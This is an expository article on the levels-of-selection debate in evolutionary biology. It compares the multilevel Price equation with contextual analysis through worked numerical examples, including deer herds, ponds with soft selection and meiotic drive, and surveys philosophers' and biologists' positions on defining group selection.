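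The first argument is strong for finding out whether the group affects its members. It is weaker against someone who uses "group selection" to mean only that some groups contribute more descendants than others. Okasha accepts that no argument can refute someone who simply stipulates that meaning, though he thinks some reasons for choosing a concept can be better than others. In a companion paper, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), Okasha compared three ways of dividing the change and found none wholly satisfactory. One allows group selection when fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, and the other two allow it when all groups are equally fit. In 2004 he still preferred contextual analysis even for equally fit groups, but he gave up that view in his 2006 book.

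In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank rejects the idea that contextual analysis competes with the Price equation. He describes contextual analysis as a form of path analysis, a long-established use of regression to divide variation among possible causes. He argues that the trait z in the Price equation is a placeholder, and that biologists need not treat it as the only cause of fitness. They can refine the Price equation by substituting a more detailed model of fitness for w, as in the derivation above.

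Frank is right about the undivided equation, since the contextual formula follows from it in a few lines. But Okasha compares the contextual formula with the multilevel equation, whose between-group term many biologists have used to measure group selection. The two formulas are consistent, but one gives 0.5 for the eight individuals and the other gives 0.4375, so a biologist who wants to report the strength of group selection still has to choose between them.

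### The same regression in kin selection

Kin selection theorists use almost the same regression. Dividing the contextual formula by Var(z) gives

w̄ Δz̄ / Var(z) = b1 + b2 R

where R is Var(Z)/Var(z), the share of the variance between groups, which measures relatedness here as it did in the sex-ratio calculation. Lehtonen notes that this measure counts an individual as a member of its own group. With −b1 as the cost and b2 as the benefit, the trait spreads if b2 R is greater than −b1. This condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, has the same form as KF > k in Hamilton's model. In the eight-member example the cost is 1, the benefit is 8 and R is 0.25, so the benefit side is 2 and the trait spreads.

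If Z excludes the individual's own trait, the regression gives the same cost of −1 and relatedness of zero found earlier in Hamilton's notation, with a benefit of 6. The net result is 1 in both versions, but carriers seem to lose fitness in one and gain it in the other. A biologist who claims that a trait is costly therefore needs to specify which average they used.

The two research traditions mostly differ in how they use the equation. Kin selection theorists often look for the trait value at which selection stops, while biologists who use contextual analysis measure selection in a population that has not reached that value. Lehtonen attributes most of this contrast to the habits of the two fields and finds very little difference in their logic.

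### Group traits that are not averages

The regression can include any other group trait that affects members, such as the group's size, its density or the pattern of contacts among them. If Y is the group trait, the group's contribution becomes b2 Cov(Y, z), because the simplification to a variance works only for averages. Group size might strongly affect survival without helping to spread a trait, if carriers are equally common in large and small groups.

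A network of contacts can supply variables for both levels. The number of companions a monkey grooms is an individual trait, and the proportion of pairs in the troop that groom each other is a group trait. A monkey might do well because it is well connected itself or because its troop is.

Different group traits may explain the same data equally well. In the version of the example where group B has eight members, two carriers with one offspring each and six non-carriers with two each, a regression on z and Z gives slopes of −1 for z and 8 for Z. A regression on z and group size gives −1 for z and −1 for each additional member. Both fit every individual perfectly, and both give a group contribution of 0.444. The benefit of living in group A could come from its many carriers or from its small size, and no further analysis of two groups can show which. The biologist would need to study groups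 that differ in size but not in composition, or in composition but not in size.

### Estimating the slopes from real data

If a biologist counts every individual and all its offspring, the two contributions exactly describe what happened in that population. Statistical uncertainty matters when the counts cover only a sample, or when the biologist wants to know whether the pattern would appear again.

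#### How many observations there are

Standard regression software treats every individual as an independent observation. But members of a group share food, weather and predators, so their errors tend to be similar. A study of 100 groups of ten has 1,000 individuals but only 100 values of Z. If the errors of two members of a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of the slope between groups is about 1.4 times the software's estimate. Studying more groups reduces this uncertainty much more than studying more members of each group.

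Many social scientists now use hierarchical linear models, which let each group have its own baseline fitness and sometimes its own slope. If all groups are the same size, adding separate baselines leaves the estimates of b1 and b2 unchanged but corrects their uncertainty. If the sizes differ, b2 can change, and the two contributions may no longer add up exactly to the covariance. Bourrat recommends these models because he thinks they separate the causes of fitness better than contextual analysis does.

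#### When own trait and group trait are nearly the same

A group average that includes the individual is correlated with the individual's own trait unless all groups have the same average. Even in groups formed at random, the expected correlation is about one divided by the square root of group size, or 0.5 for groups of four. As members of each group become more alike, the correlation approaches one and the regression has fewer mixed groups in which to compare carriers with non-carriers.

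If every group contains only one type, Z equals z for everyone, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Suppose that carriers in all-carrier groups leave seven offspring and non-carriers in the other groups leave none. Any two slopes that sum to 7 fit these data, including −1 and 8, or 7 and 0. The Price equation attributes all selection to differences between groups, whichever pair of slopes is the true one.

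#### Variables left out and errors of measurement

If carriers tend to live where food is plentiful and the regression leaves out food, b2 will include some of the effect of food. Adding food supply to the regression can correct this, unless food and Z are perfectly correlated. A biologist can also move individuals between groups at random, which breaks the link between an individual's trait and its surroundings.

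Measurement error can produce an apparent group effect where none exists. Suppose that only an animal's own height affects its fitness, but half of the measured variance in height within groups is error. The estimate of b1 will be about half its true value. In large groups, however, the errors mostly cancel in the group average, so the slope between groups stays close to the true individual effect. Since b2 is the slope between groups minus b1, its estimate will be about half the true individual effect, when it should be zero.

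#### Comparing the strength of the two effects

The slopes b1 and b2 depend on the units of the traits, so biologists often convert them to the change in fitness per standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of each trait. In the eight-member example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for z and 0.25 for Z, so the standardized slopes are −0.5 and 2. Dividing these by mean fitness gives −0.14 and 0.57.

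The group effect is therefore eight times as strong as the individual effect in the original units, four times as strong when each trait is divided by its own standard deviation, and twice as strong in its contribution to evolutionary change. Some biologists divide both traits by the standard deviation of z, which gives a ratio of eight again. Two studies can report very different strengths of group selection just because they scaled Z differently.

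#### When the effect of a trait depends on the group

The basic regression assumes that a carrier gains or loses the same amount in every group. Dudley gives a possible exception, in which several plants feed the same underground fungus and receive minerals from it. Feeding the fungus may benefit a plant when few others do, but if the fungus is already well fed, the plant may do better by contributing less.

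To allow for such cases, biologists add an interaction term, b3 zZ. The slope for an individual's own trait is then b1 + b3 Z, which changes from group to group. Suppose that carriers in group A leave seven offspring instead of five, and everyone else's fitness stays the same. Carriers now leave one more offspring than non-carriers in A and one fewer in B. The basic regression averages these differences and gives b1 = 0, as if an individual's own trait made no difference. With the interaction term, b1 is −2, b2 is 8 and b3 is 4, and the formula again fits all eight individuals.

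But the interaction term also makes it harder to divide the evolutionary change between levels. The total covariance is 0.625, with the own-trait term contributing −0.5, the group term +0.5 and the interaction term +0.625. If the biologist instead measures both traits as deviations from their means, a common practice, the predictions for every individual stay the same, but the group term now contributes the entire 0.625 and the other two contribute nothing. The apparent amount of group selection therefore depends on the choice of zero point, even when the animals are the same. Lehtonen also warns about leaving the interaction out, because the slopes from fitting a straight-line formula to such data may have no clear causal meaning.

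## When groups differ only because their members do

George Williams contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. If each deer escapes predators by its own speed, a herd of fast deer loses few members only because few of them are slow. Williams called this a fortuitous group benefit and denied that the herd's speed was a group adaptation. The between-group term of the Price equation still includes this benefit.

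The philosopher Elliott Sober made the same point in 1984 with organisms whose fitness depends only on their own height. Groups of tall organisms have higher average fitness than groups of short ones, but an organism of a given height does equally well in either. Sober concluded, as Okasha recounts, that differences in fitness between groups are not enough to show group selection. Sober (2008), in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, gives a more extreme example in which one group of zebras is all fast, another is all slow, and the fast group is less likely to die out. All the variance in fitness is between the groups, so by the Price equation there is group selection and no individual selection, even if the only cause is that lions catch slow zebras.

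### Eight individuals without a group effect

Suppose groups A and B have the same members as before, but fitness now depends only on an individual's own trait, w = 1 + 2z. In either group, a carrier leaves three offspring and a non-carrier leaves one.

| Group | Carriers (w = 3) | Non-carriers (w = 1) | Offspring | Group mean trait (Z) | Group mean fitness (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
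| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Carriers leave 12 of the 16 offspring, so their share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Mean fitness is 2, and the covariance of fitness and trait is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The slope of fitness on the trait is 2 both between and within groups. Multiplying this slope by the between-group variance of 0.0625 gives a between-group term of 0.125, and multiplying it by the within-group variance of 0.1875 gives a within-group term of 0.375. Under the Price equation, a quarter of the selection is therefore group selection.

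In contextual analysis, b1 is 2 and b2 is 0, because moving to the other group would not change anyone's number of offspring. The whole 0.5 is therefore individual selection.

The same thing happens for any trait that affects only its bearer. If w = a + bz, averaging over a group's members gives W = a + bZ. The between-group term is then b Var(Z), the total is b Var(z), and

between-group share = Var(Z) / Var(z)

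The slope b cancels, so the share is the same whether the trait helps its bearer a great deal, helps it slightly or harms it. The share depends only on how individuals are sorted into groups. We can see this by rearranging the same eight individuals without changing anyone's number of offspring:

| Carriers in the two groups | Between-group term | Within-group term | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
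| 4 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

Carriers reach 75 per cent in every row. Even random sorting produces a between-group term. Hamilton's variances for random groups of n imply that, on average, 1/n of the selection is between groups, which is a tenth for groups of ten. If a biologist paired animals at random from a list, half of the selection would on average be between pairs, even if some of the paired animals had never met.

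### By-products in both directions

In his 2006 book, Okasha called such effects cross-level by-products, meaning fitness differences at one level that exist only because of selection at another. Among the deer, selection on individuals produces a fitness difference between herds. If the effects of an individual's own trait and its group's trait add up, this by-product is b1 Var(Z), the term that the two methods assign to different levels. In the new example, it is the entire between-group term of 0.125.

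A fitness difference between individuals can also be a by-product of a difference between groups. Suppose every member of a group has fitness 1 + 4Z, so everyone in A leaves four offspring and everyone in B leaves two. Carriers leave 3.5 offspring on average and non-carriers 2.5, but only because more carriers live in A. Within each group, the two types do equally well. The Price equation and contextual analysis both assign the total of 0.25 to the group. Bourrat interprets the group part of contextual analysis, b2 Var(Z), as this kind of by-product.

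He adds that contextual analysis does not remove by-products completely, because the group mean includes the individual's own trait. In the example above, a carrier raises its group's mean by a quarter and so adds one offspring to its own total. The same fitness rule can be written as w = 1 + z + 3X, where X is the average trait of the other three members. Companions affect fitness, but carriers in these two groups are no more likely than non-carriers to have carrier companions, so Cov(X, z) is zero. The neighbour approach therefore assigns the whole 0.25 to individuals, while contextual analysis assigns it to groups.

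Bourrat also argues that effects of the group can enter the Price equation's within-group term. Suppose a herd defends a pasture where only tall deer can reach the leaves. Tall deer then do better than short deer in the same herd partly because the herd defends the pasture. A benefit that every member receives equally cannot enter the term, since it does not change the differences between members. How much of the tall deer's advantage counts as a by-product depends on how one defines a cause.

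### Group selection by definition

A defender of the Price partition can reply that "group selection" just means that some groups leave more descendants than others. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, treat this as one of two legitimate meanings. The other is selection that results from the group's effects on fitness.

The first meaning is consistent, but it makes group selection easy to produce. Rearranging the eight individuals on paper changed the group share from none of the selection to all of it, without affecting any of them. Shelton and Michod call groups that have no effect on their members pseudo-groups, and few biologists would want to explain a trait by selection among them.

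Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson avoid this result by restricting what counts as a group. An animal's "trait group" consists of the other animals whose trait affects its fitness. If only a deer's own speed affects its fitness, there are no trait groups for speed, and so no group selection.

However, this restriction makes the answer change abruptly when the herd has even a tiny effect on fitness. If w = 1 + 2z + 0.01Z, the herds qualify as trait groups, and the between-group term, which did not apply before, is 0.1256. Almost all of that is still the by-product. In contextual analysis, the group contribution rises from zero to only 0.0006. Okasha also argues that the reason for defining groups by their effects on fitness is a reason to prefer contextual analysis, which tests for those effects. Sober and Wilson themselves wrote in a footnote that the contextual approach was superior,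 though they thought the difference unimportant for their purposes.

### Where selection occurs and why

A more modest reply is that the Price partition describes where selection occurs but not why. Group A leaves 10 of the 16 offspring, and the between-group term of 0.125 correctly measures how much this unequal contribution adds to the change.

This reply is right as far as it goes. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a review of Okasha's book of the same name, Kaplan considers the equation statistically correct in the height example but causally misleading. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only under substantive assumptions about the causes at work. But a biologist who gives this reply can no longer use the between-group term alone as evidence that a trait spread because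 it was good for groups.

The Price terms can still help detect a group effect if the biologist compares them with the variances. When only an individual's own trait affects fitness, and does so linearly, the between-group term's share of the total should equal Var(Z)/Var(z). Both are 25 per cent in the new example. In the original example, the variances were the same, but the between-group term was 0.4375 out of a total of 0.25, or 175 per cent. The excess shows that fitness depended on the group mean as well as on the individual's own trait.

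### When the relevant trait was not measured

Contextual analysis removes the by-product only for traits included in the regression. Suppose a deer's survival depends on whether it has a strong heart, but a biologist records only whether it has long legs. Let y be 1 if the deer has a strong heart and 0 otherwise, and let its fitness be 1 + 2y.

| Herd | Deer | Long legs (z) | Strong heart (y) | Fitness (w) |
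|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither the legs nor the herd affects anyone's fitness. But long-legged deer leave as many offspring as short-legged deer in herd A and two more in herd B, so the average slope within herds, b1, is 1. The herds' mean fitnesses are 3 and 1.5, which gives a slope between herds of 3. The group coefficient, b2, is 3 − 1 = 2, so contextual analysis assigns a third of the total, 0.125 out of 0.375, to a group effect that does not exist.

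Adding an interaction between leg length (z) and the herd's average (Z) would not reveal the mistake, even though the resulting formula, w = 3z + 4Z − 4zZ, predicts the fitness of all eight deer exactly. Only adding y to the regression corrects the error. The coefficient of y is then 2, and all the others are zero.

The spurious coefficient appears because a herd's average leg length gives information about a deer's heart that its own legs do not. A short-legged deer has a strong heart in A and a weak one in B. In general, if an unmeasured individual trait y adds c offspring per unit and nothing else affects fitness,

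b2 = c × (slope of y on z between groups − slope of y on z within groups)

Here this is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2. If the two traits were associated equally strongly between and within herds, the omission would not produce a group effect.

Biologists knew about this weakness in ordinary selection studies before they applied the regression to groups. Pigliucci cites Mitchell-Olds and Shaw's 1987 advice to use such regressions mainly to suggest hypotheses about selection. He recommends structural equation modelling, which lets a biologist specify and test several causal paths between variables, but the biologist still needs some idea of which causes to include. An experiment can be more direct. If a biologist swapped the short-legged deer in A with a short-legged deer from B, both herds would keep the same average leg length. With b2 = 2, the regression predicts that the deer from A would leave one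 fewer offspring in B, but it would actually still leave three.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, uses a different example to criticize the Price partition. Four individuals live in two pairs, with trait values of 1 and 2 in the first and 2 and 3 in the second, and each leaves as many offspring as its trait value. Bourrat then lowers the trait value of 2 in the second pair to 1 but keeps that individual's offspring at two. The slope within the second pair halves and the slope between pairs doubles. He concludes that the Price equation cannot measure selection at one level independently of the other, and he uses a second example to reach the same conclusion about contextual analysis.

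In the first example, the change also raises b2 from 0 to 1.4. If an individual leaves two offspring when its trait value predicts one, something else must have caused the extra offspring, and the regression attributes part of that unmeasured cause to the pair. The increase is therefore not necessarily a fault in the regression itself.

### Herds that contain only one type

Sober's zebras are a problem for contextual analysis too, because the regression cannot separate the effect of z from the effect of Z when every herd contains only one type. Bourrat overlooks this when he describes the height example with no variation inside groups and says contextual analysis gives the right answer.

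Lions could hunt zebras in two ways. They might chase any herd and catch the slow zebras, or they might judge the average speed of each herd and attack the slower one, a possibility Sober has also raised. A slow zebra in a fast herd would be in danger in the first case and fairly safe in the second. But there are no such zebras, so the survival records could be exactly the same in both cases.

Shelton and Michod met this problem in a model of volvocine green algae, whose simplest colonies consist of a few nearly identical cells. They compare a cell's actual fitness with its counterfactual fitness, Ω, which is the fitness it would have with the same trait outside any group that affected it. The total then divides into

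w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(Ω, z) + Cov(w − Ω, z)

The first term is the selection that would occur without any group effect, and the second is selection that depends on the group. In a pseudo-group, Ω equals w and the second term is zero.

Suppose four carriers form one colony and leave three descendants each, while four non-carriers form another and leave one each. The covariance between carrying the trait and number of descendants is 0.5, all of it between colonies. If solitary cells would leave the same numbers, the whole 0.5 is individual selection. If solitary carriers would leave only 1.5 descendants and solitary non-carriers one, individual selection accounts for 0.125 and the effect of the colony for 0.375. Unlike the trait-group definition, this division changes gradually as the effect of the colony grows.

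To use the formula, a biologist has to know how the cells would do alone. This is feasible for algae that can live singly but harder for organisms that depend on their group. In Shelton and Michod's account, cells become worse at living alone as a colony becomes more integrated. Once no cell can reproduce outside the colony, Ω is zero for every trait value, and the formula assigns all the selection to the group, including any advantage that a trait would give a cell in every colony.

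## When every group produces the same number of offspring

Suppose groups A and B live in separate ponds, and each pond has enough food for exactly 16 young. Carriers are better at getting food, so they leave four more offspring than the non-carriers in their own pond.

| Group | Carriers | Non-carriers | Offspring | Group mean trait (Z) | Group mean fitness (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (w = 5) | 1 (w = 1) | 16 | 0.75 | 4 |
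| B | 1 (w = 7) | 3 (w = 3) | 16 | 0.25 | 4 |

Carriers leave 22 of the 32 offspring, so their share rises from 50 to 68.75 per cent, and mean fitness times this change is 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75. Both groups have the same mean fitness, so the between-group term of the Price equation is zero. Within each group, the slope of fitness on the trait is 4 and the variance of the trait is 0.1875, so the within-group term is 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75 and accounts for the whole change.

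In contextual analysis, b1 is also 4, the difference in offspring number between a carrier and a non-carrier in the same group. But each type leaves two fewer offspring in A than in B, and Z is 0.5 higher in A, so b2 is −2/0.5 = −4. The individual part is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the group part is −4 × 0.0625 = −0.25. The main objection to contextual analysis is that, by this method, there is group selection against the trait even though both groups produce the same number of offspring.

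### Soft and hard selection

Biologists call the process in the ponds soft selection. Every group contributes the same number of offspring per member, so individuals compete only within their group. In hard selection, an individual's fitness does not depend on its companions, as when deer escape predators by their own speed, and groups with fitter members leave more offspring. The terms come from the geneticist Bruce Wallace. *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection* (Wade 1985) uses covariances to relate both processes to kin selection and group selection.

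Many cases could lie between the two. Let c be a carrier's advantage over a non-carrier in the same group, and let s measure how far carriers gain at their companions' expense:

w = a + c(z − sZ)

Selection is hard if s is 0 and soft if s is 1. The Price between-group term is c(1 − s) Var(Z), while the group term in contextual analysis is −cs Var(Z). With c = 4, s = 0.5 and the same group compositions, the Price term is +0.125 and the contextual term is −0.125. Selection between groups therefore favours the trait according to the Price equation, but group selection opposes it with the same strength according to contextual analysis. The two methods give opposite signs for every value of s between 0 and 1.

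### What the negative coefficient measures

Goodnight, Schwartz and Stevens showed in 1992 that b2 equals −b1 under soft selection, because the slope between groups, b1 + b2, must be zero when every group produces the same number of offspring. They accepted the negative coefficient as a real effect and regarded soft selection as a form of group selection, because an individual's fitness depends on the group it lives in.

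The ponds illustrate this dependence. If one non-carrier in pond B became a carrier, it would leave six offspring instead of three, and the other three members would each leave one fewer.

The group part of −0.25 reflects how much carriers lose by being unevenly spread between the ponds. If each pond held two carriers and two non-carriers, carriers would leave six offspring each and non-carriers two, and the carriers' share would rise to 75 per cent. In the example it rises only to 68.75 per cent, because three of the four carriers live in the same pond and compete with one another. The shortfall of 6.25 percentage points is 0.25 divided by the mean fitness of 4.

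The Price equation accounts for the same shortfall without any group selection. When the carriers are unevenly distributed, the variance within groups is 0.1875 instead of 0.25, so selection within groups has a smaller effect.

This description seems more natural if all four carriers live in one pond and all four non-carriers in the other. Every individual then leaves four offspring, and the trait does not spread. With the same fitness rule, w = 4 + 4z − 4Z, contextual analysis still gives an individual part of +1 and a group part of −1. A defender of contextual analysis could answer that opposing forces may cancel, but both of these supposed forces come from the same competition for food, in a population where everyone leaves the same number of offspring.

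### Okasha's objection and Earnshaw's reply

Okasha counts the negative coefficient against contextual analysis. According to Bourrat, he appeals to the common view that there is selection among groups only if groups differ in fitness, whether one counts their offspring individuals or their offspring groups. He raises the same objection to the neighbour approach. In the ponds, that approach agrees with the Price equation, giving 0.75 for individuals and 0 for groups, but only because carriers and non-carriers have the same average number of carrier companions. The coefficient for the companions' average trait is still −3.

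Okasha also applied both methods to genes. An animal has two alleles of a gene, so we can treat alleles as individuals and animals as groups of two. In his example, AA animals produce four gametes (sperm or eggs), AB animals three and BB animals two. Because of meiotic drive, two of the three gametes from an AB animal carry A. Each A allele therefore leaves two copies and each B allele leaves one, whatever its partner. Contextual analysis gives a group coefficient of zero, even though AA animals produce twice as many gametes as BB animals. Both terms of the Price equation are positive.

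These numbers have the same form as those for the fast and slow deer, since fitness depends only on the individual's own trait. Most biologists would deny selection between the herds but accept it between the animals. No method that uses only traits, fitness and group membership can give both answers. Bourrat replies that alleles and organisms belong to different biological hierarchies, so the example involves multilevel selection of the second kind, which contextual analysis was never meant to cover. However, Okasha measures the success of both alleles and animals in gametes, as the first kind requires, so this reply does not seem to remove the difficulty.

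In *Group selection and contextual analysis* (2015), Earnshaw defends contextual analysis, arguing that Okasha's problem cases can be resolved and presenting new problem cases for the Price approach. Earnshaw concludes that the Price approach is suitable for multilevel selection of the second kind but not of the first. But when the effect of an individual's trait depends on its group's trait, Earnshaw thinks there may be no determinate answer to how much selection occurs at each level.

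Competition for food can easily produce such an interaction. Suppose carriers are twice as strong as non-carriers, and parents in each pond share the 16 places in proportion to their strength.

| Group | Carrier's offspring | Non-carrier's offspring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.57 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| B | 6.40 | 3.20 | 3.20 |

A regression with an interaction term fits all eight individuals exactly, but the group part again depends on where zero is set on the trait scale. It is −0.114 with the original trait values and −0.171 with deviations from the means, so Earnshaw's conclusion seems right for the regression. The Price terms, zero and 0.514, do not depend on the zero point.

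Bourrat has a different objection to contextual analysis. In his example of soft selection, groups contain black, grey and white individuals, and two groups have the same mean trait but different compositions. A black individual leaves four offspring in one and five in the other. If its own trait and the group mean were the only causes of its fitness, it would leave the same number in both. He therefore adds a third variable that can differ from group to group. The problem does not arise in the ponds, where the mean fixes each group's composition and the formula fits exactly. Even in his example, the unequal numbers may show only that fitness depends on some feature of the group besides its mean.

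Bourrat's criticism of the Price equation matters more here, because a between-group term of zero can mean either that groups have no effect on fitness or that two effects cancel. In the ponds, the term is zero because it is the sum of b1 Var(Z), which is +0.25, and b2 Var(Z), which is −0.25.

### Does group selection require groups to differ in fitness?

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, bases his answer on the general form of the Price equation. A description of selection must specify the units under selection, the population in which they compete, the trait that may change, and the measure of success. For group selection, the units are groups competing in a population of groups. The trait is the average of the group members' genetic trait values, and the measure of success is their average fitness. Under this definition, group selection can occur only if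 groups differ in average fitness.

In a critique published the same year, Goodnight objected that Gardner's definition detects group selection even when individuals do not affect one another. He argued that biologists should instead use contextual analysis, and in his view an effect of the group on its members' fitness counts as group selection.

Gardner replied in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection* that contextual analysis treats the individual as the unit of selection, which is how it can find group selection among equally fit groups. He considers both methods useful. In his view, contextual analysis measures how selection adapts individuals to their group surroundings, while the Price between-group term measures the selection that can adapt groups.

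Gardner also welcomed the result that Goodnight had criticized. If some groups happen to have more members with good eyesight, part of the selection for eyesight occurs between groups, and he sees no reason to exclude it. He thinks biologists should use kin selection theory to separate social from nonsocial effects. The multilevel Price equation is meant instead to separate the selection that produces group adaptations from the selection within groups that undermines them.

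Gardner's argument fits the ponds well. Each pond produces 16 young however common the carriers become, so selection does not make the groups more productive.

But it fits the deer less well. With w = 1 + 2z, carriers increase from 50 to 75 per cent, which raises mean fitness from 2 to 2.5. Three quarters of that improvement comes from selection within herds, which is supposed to undermine groups. Gardner could reply that a herd's greater speed is not an adaptation of the herd, because selection within herds did not favour speed for its benefit to the herd. His claim about adaptation may therefore still hold, but the between-group term does not measure how much selection improves the output of groups.

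### Keeping the method separate from the definition

McLoone (2015), in *Some Criticism of the Contextual Approach, and a Few Proposals*, criticizes both approaches. He argues that the contextual approach is ambiguous and that it classifies as group selection some processes that are even less plausible examples than critics had noticed. Part of the ambiguity is whether group selection requires only that the group trait affect fitness or also that groups differ in that trait. For example, if each pond has two carriers, b2 is still −4 under the same fitness rule, but the group part is zero. McLoone also finds a paradox, the "vanishing selection problem", in Sober and Wilson's version of the Price approach. He says this version gives the wrong answer about whether group selection is present in a whole family of cases. He proposes his own account of group selection to handle the counterexamples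 to both approaches, but keeps contextual analysis as a statistical tool.

Jeler's *Explanatory goals and explanatory means in multilevel selection theory* separates the definition from the statistics more completely. It points out that biologists use "multilevel selection of the first kind" both for the spread of an individual trait, which they want to explain, and for a process that might explain it. Group selection is only one such process, and more than one type of group selection may help explain the same individual trait.

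Jeler argues that neither statistical method contains a definition of group selection, so the fact that a method works well in a particular case is not evidence for one definition over another. This conflicts with Okasha and Paternotte's suggestion that the choice of equation depends on what one means by individual and group selection.

One of Jeler's hypothetical examples resembles soft selection. Predators attack dense groups less often than sparse ones, and each attack kills two small animals and one large one, whatever the group's composition. Density therefore determines how many animals die, and body size affects only which ones. A regression on body size and group density would show that small animals do worse, which seems to imply, wrongly, that groups with more small animals lose more members. Jeler recommends a form of the Price equation for such cases, and also for cases in which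 composition has no effect on a group's output, as in the ponds.

### Two causal models for the same numbers

A different process could also have produced the 32 offspring in the ponds. Suppose food is plentiful and a carrier leaves four more offspring than a non-carrier wherever it lives. Carriers also attract predators, which take the same number of young from every parent in a pond, and more where there are more carriers. If each parent loses 4Z young, the table is the same as before. The ponds' equal output is now a coincidence, and a pond with many carriers suffers real harm as a group.

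Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue that the two statistical methods disagree because they assume different causal processes. Suppose an individual's fitness is the sum of an individual component and a group component, plus a constant. In contextual analysis, these components are b1 z and b2 Z. The Price equation corresponds to

w = a + b1 (z − Z) + (b1 + b2) Z

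where b1 (z − Z) is the individual component and the rest, apart from the constant, belongs to the group. Multiplying out the brackets gives the contextual formula again, so both predict the same fitness for everyone. The covariance of each component with the trait gives the corresponding part of the evolutionary change.

Contextual analysis assumes that an individual's own trait adds the same amount to its fitness whoever else is in the group, whereas in the Price version the trait's effect depends on how the individual compares with the rest of its group, as it would if they were competing. The individual components then sum to zero in each group, because one member's gain is another's loss. Thies and Watson draw the two versions as causal graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, and only the Price graph has an arrow from the group trait to the individual component.

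In the ponds, a is 4, and the components are as follows:

| Member | Fitness | Individual component, contextual | Group component, contextual | Individual component, Price | Group component, Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, carrier | 5 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| A, non-carrier | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| B, carrier | 7 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| B, non-carrier | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the members compete for a fixed supply of food, the Price columns are correct. Thies and Watson agree with Goodnight, Schwartz and Stevens that the group trait affects an individual's fitness, but classify this as competition within the group, because an extra carrier does not change the group's average output. They conclude that contextual analysis wrongly treats this competition as an effect on the group as a whole. By the same reasoning, the contextual columns are correct in the predator story, and the group part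 of −0.25 measures group selection that the Price equation does not detect.

For the deer, w = 1 + 2z. The contextual version has an individual component of 2z and no group component, which is right if each deer's fitness depends only on its own speed. The Price version has an individual component of 2(z − Z) and a group component of 2Z, which would be correct only if a fast deer gained at the expense of its herd and the herd also benefited from fast deer by exactly enough to offset the loss. Thies and Watson therefore prefer contextual analysis here.

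Yet they prefer the Price equation for Okasha's alleles, where the formula has the same form. In an AB animal, the A allele really does gain at the B allele's expense. If meiosis were fair, half of the animal's three gametes would carry A on average, and an allele's success would depend only on the output of the animal that carried it. The effects of drive and of the animal's output happen to add up to a number that depends only on the allele.

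#### An experiment to choose between the models

Thies and Watson propose finding the right model by blocking the process through which the group trait affects the whole group, without changing any competition inside the group. In the ponds, a biologist could keep the predators out. If predators had caused the negative group coefficient, carriers would now leave eight offspring and non-carriers four in both ponds. If competition for food had caused it, everyone would leave as many offspring as before.

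Thies and Watson use the example of the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of streams. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where many males are aggressive. A biologist could stop females from moving between patches. If a male's number of offspring no longer depended on the average aggressiveness of his patch, contextual analysis would be the right method. If it still depended on that average, because males compete for the females that remain, the Price equation would be more appropriate. Thies and Watson think competition may be the more plausible explanation.

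They acknowledge that such an experiment may not be feasible in a given species. Their argument also assumes that the individual and group components are additive, and both models may be wrong, for instance when competition is partly local. To block one process without disturbing the other, a biologist must already know a good deal about how the group affects its members, which is much of what the experiment is supposed to reveal.

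### Disagreements about facts and about words

An experiment could determine whether carriers in the ponds take food from their companions or attract predators. How much of the competition in a wild population occurs inside groups is also a factual question. Gardner's claim that selection between groups is what produces group adaptations is partly factual too, but testing it would require an agreed way to recognize such an adaptation.

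But suppose the experiment shows that carriers take food. Goodnight and Okasha could then agree that the two ponds produce the same number of offspring, and agree on how many each animal leaves and how much harm a carrier does to its companions. They could still disagree about whether to call this group selection, and no further observation of the ponds would settle that. *Group Selection* (Gardner 2017) includes both meanings in one glossary entry, which attributes between-group selection either to the group's effect on individual fitness or to differences in fitness between groups.

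Thies and Watson's experiment can't settle how to define "group selection" either. A biologist who uses the term for any difference in output between groups can accept the experiment's result and still count the faster herd's extra offspring as group selection.

The ambiguity also affects how to interpret the evidence. In his reply to Goodnight, Gardner pointed out that some of the field and laboratory studies in Goodnight's review define group selection by the growth or extinction of groups, and others by a group's effect on its members' fitness. Two studies that both report group selection may therefore have found different things, and readers can check this only if both studies also give the average output of each group.

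## Causal criteria for the level of selection

The multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis both divide the total change due to selection into parts that sum to it. To decide which division is correct, a biologist needs to know what caused the differences in fitness, and data on traits and offspring numbers don't contain that information. Philosophers of biology have proposed several ways to identify those causes.

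### The objection that an identity tests nothing

Van Veelen and colleagues object that the Price equation is true of any data, so no data could count against it. Suppose, for example, that groups A and B have the same members as before, but each individual's number of offspring is the throw of a die. In A, the three carriers throw 6, 5 and 4 and the non-carrier throws 1. In B, the carrier throws 2 and the non-carriers throw 3, 2 and 1.

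The between-group term is 0.25 and the within-group term is 0.375, which add up to the correct total of 0.625, even though neither the trait nor the group affected how many offspring anyone had. Contextual analysis has the same problem with these eight individuals, giving b1 = 2 and b2 = 2. With hundreds of groups, a statistical test would show that such slopes are no larger than chance would produce, but that test is not part of the equation.

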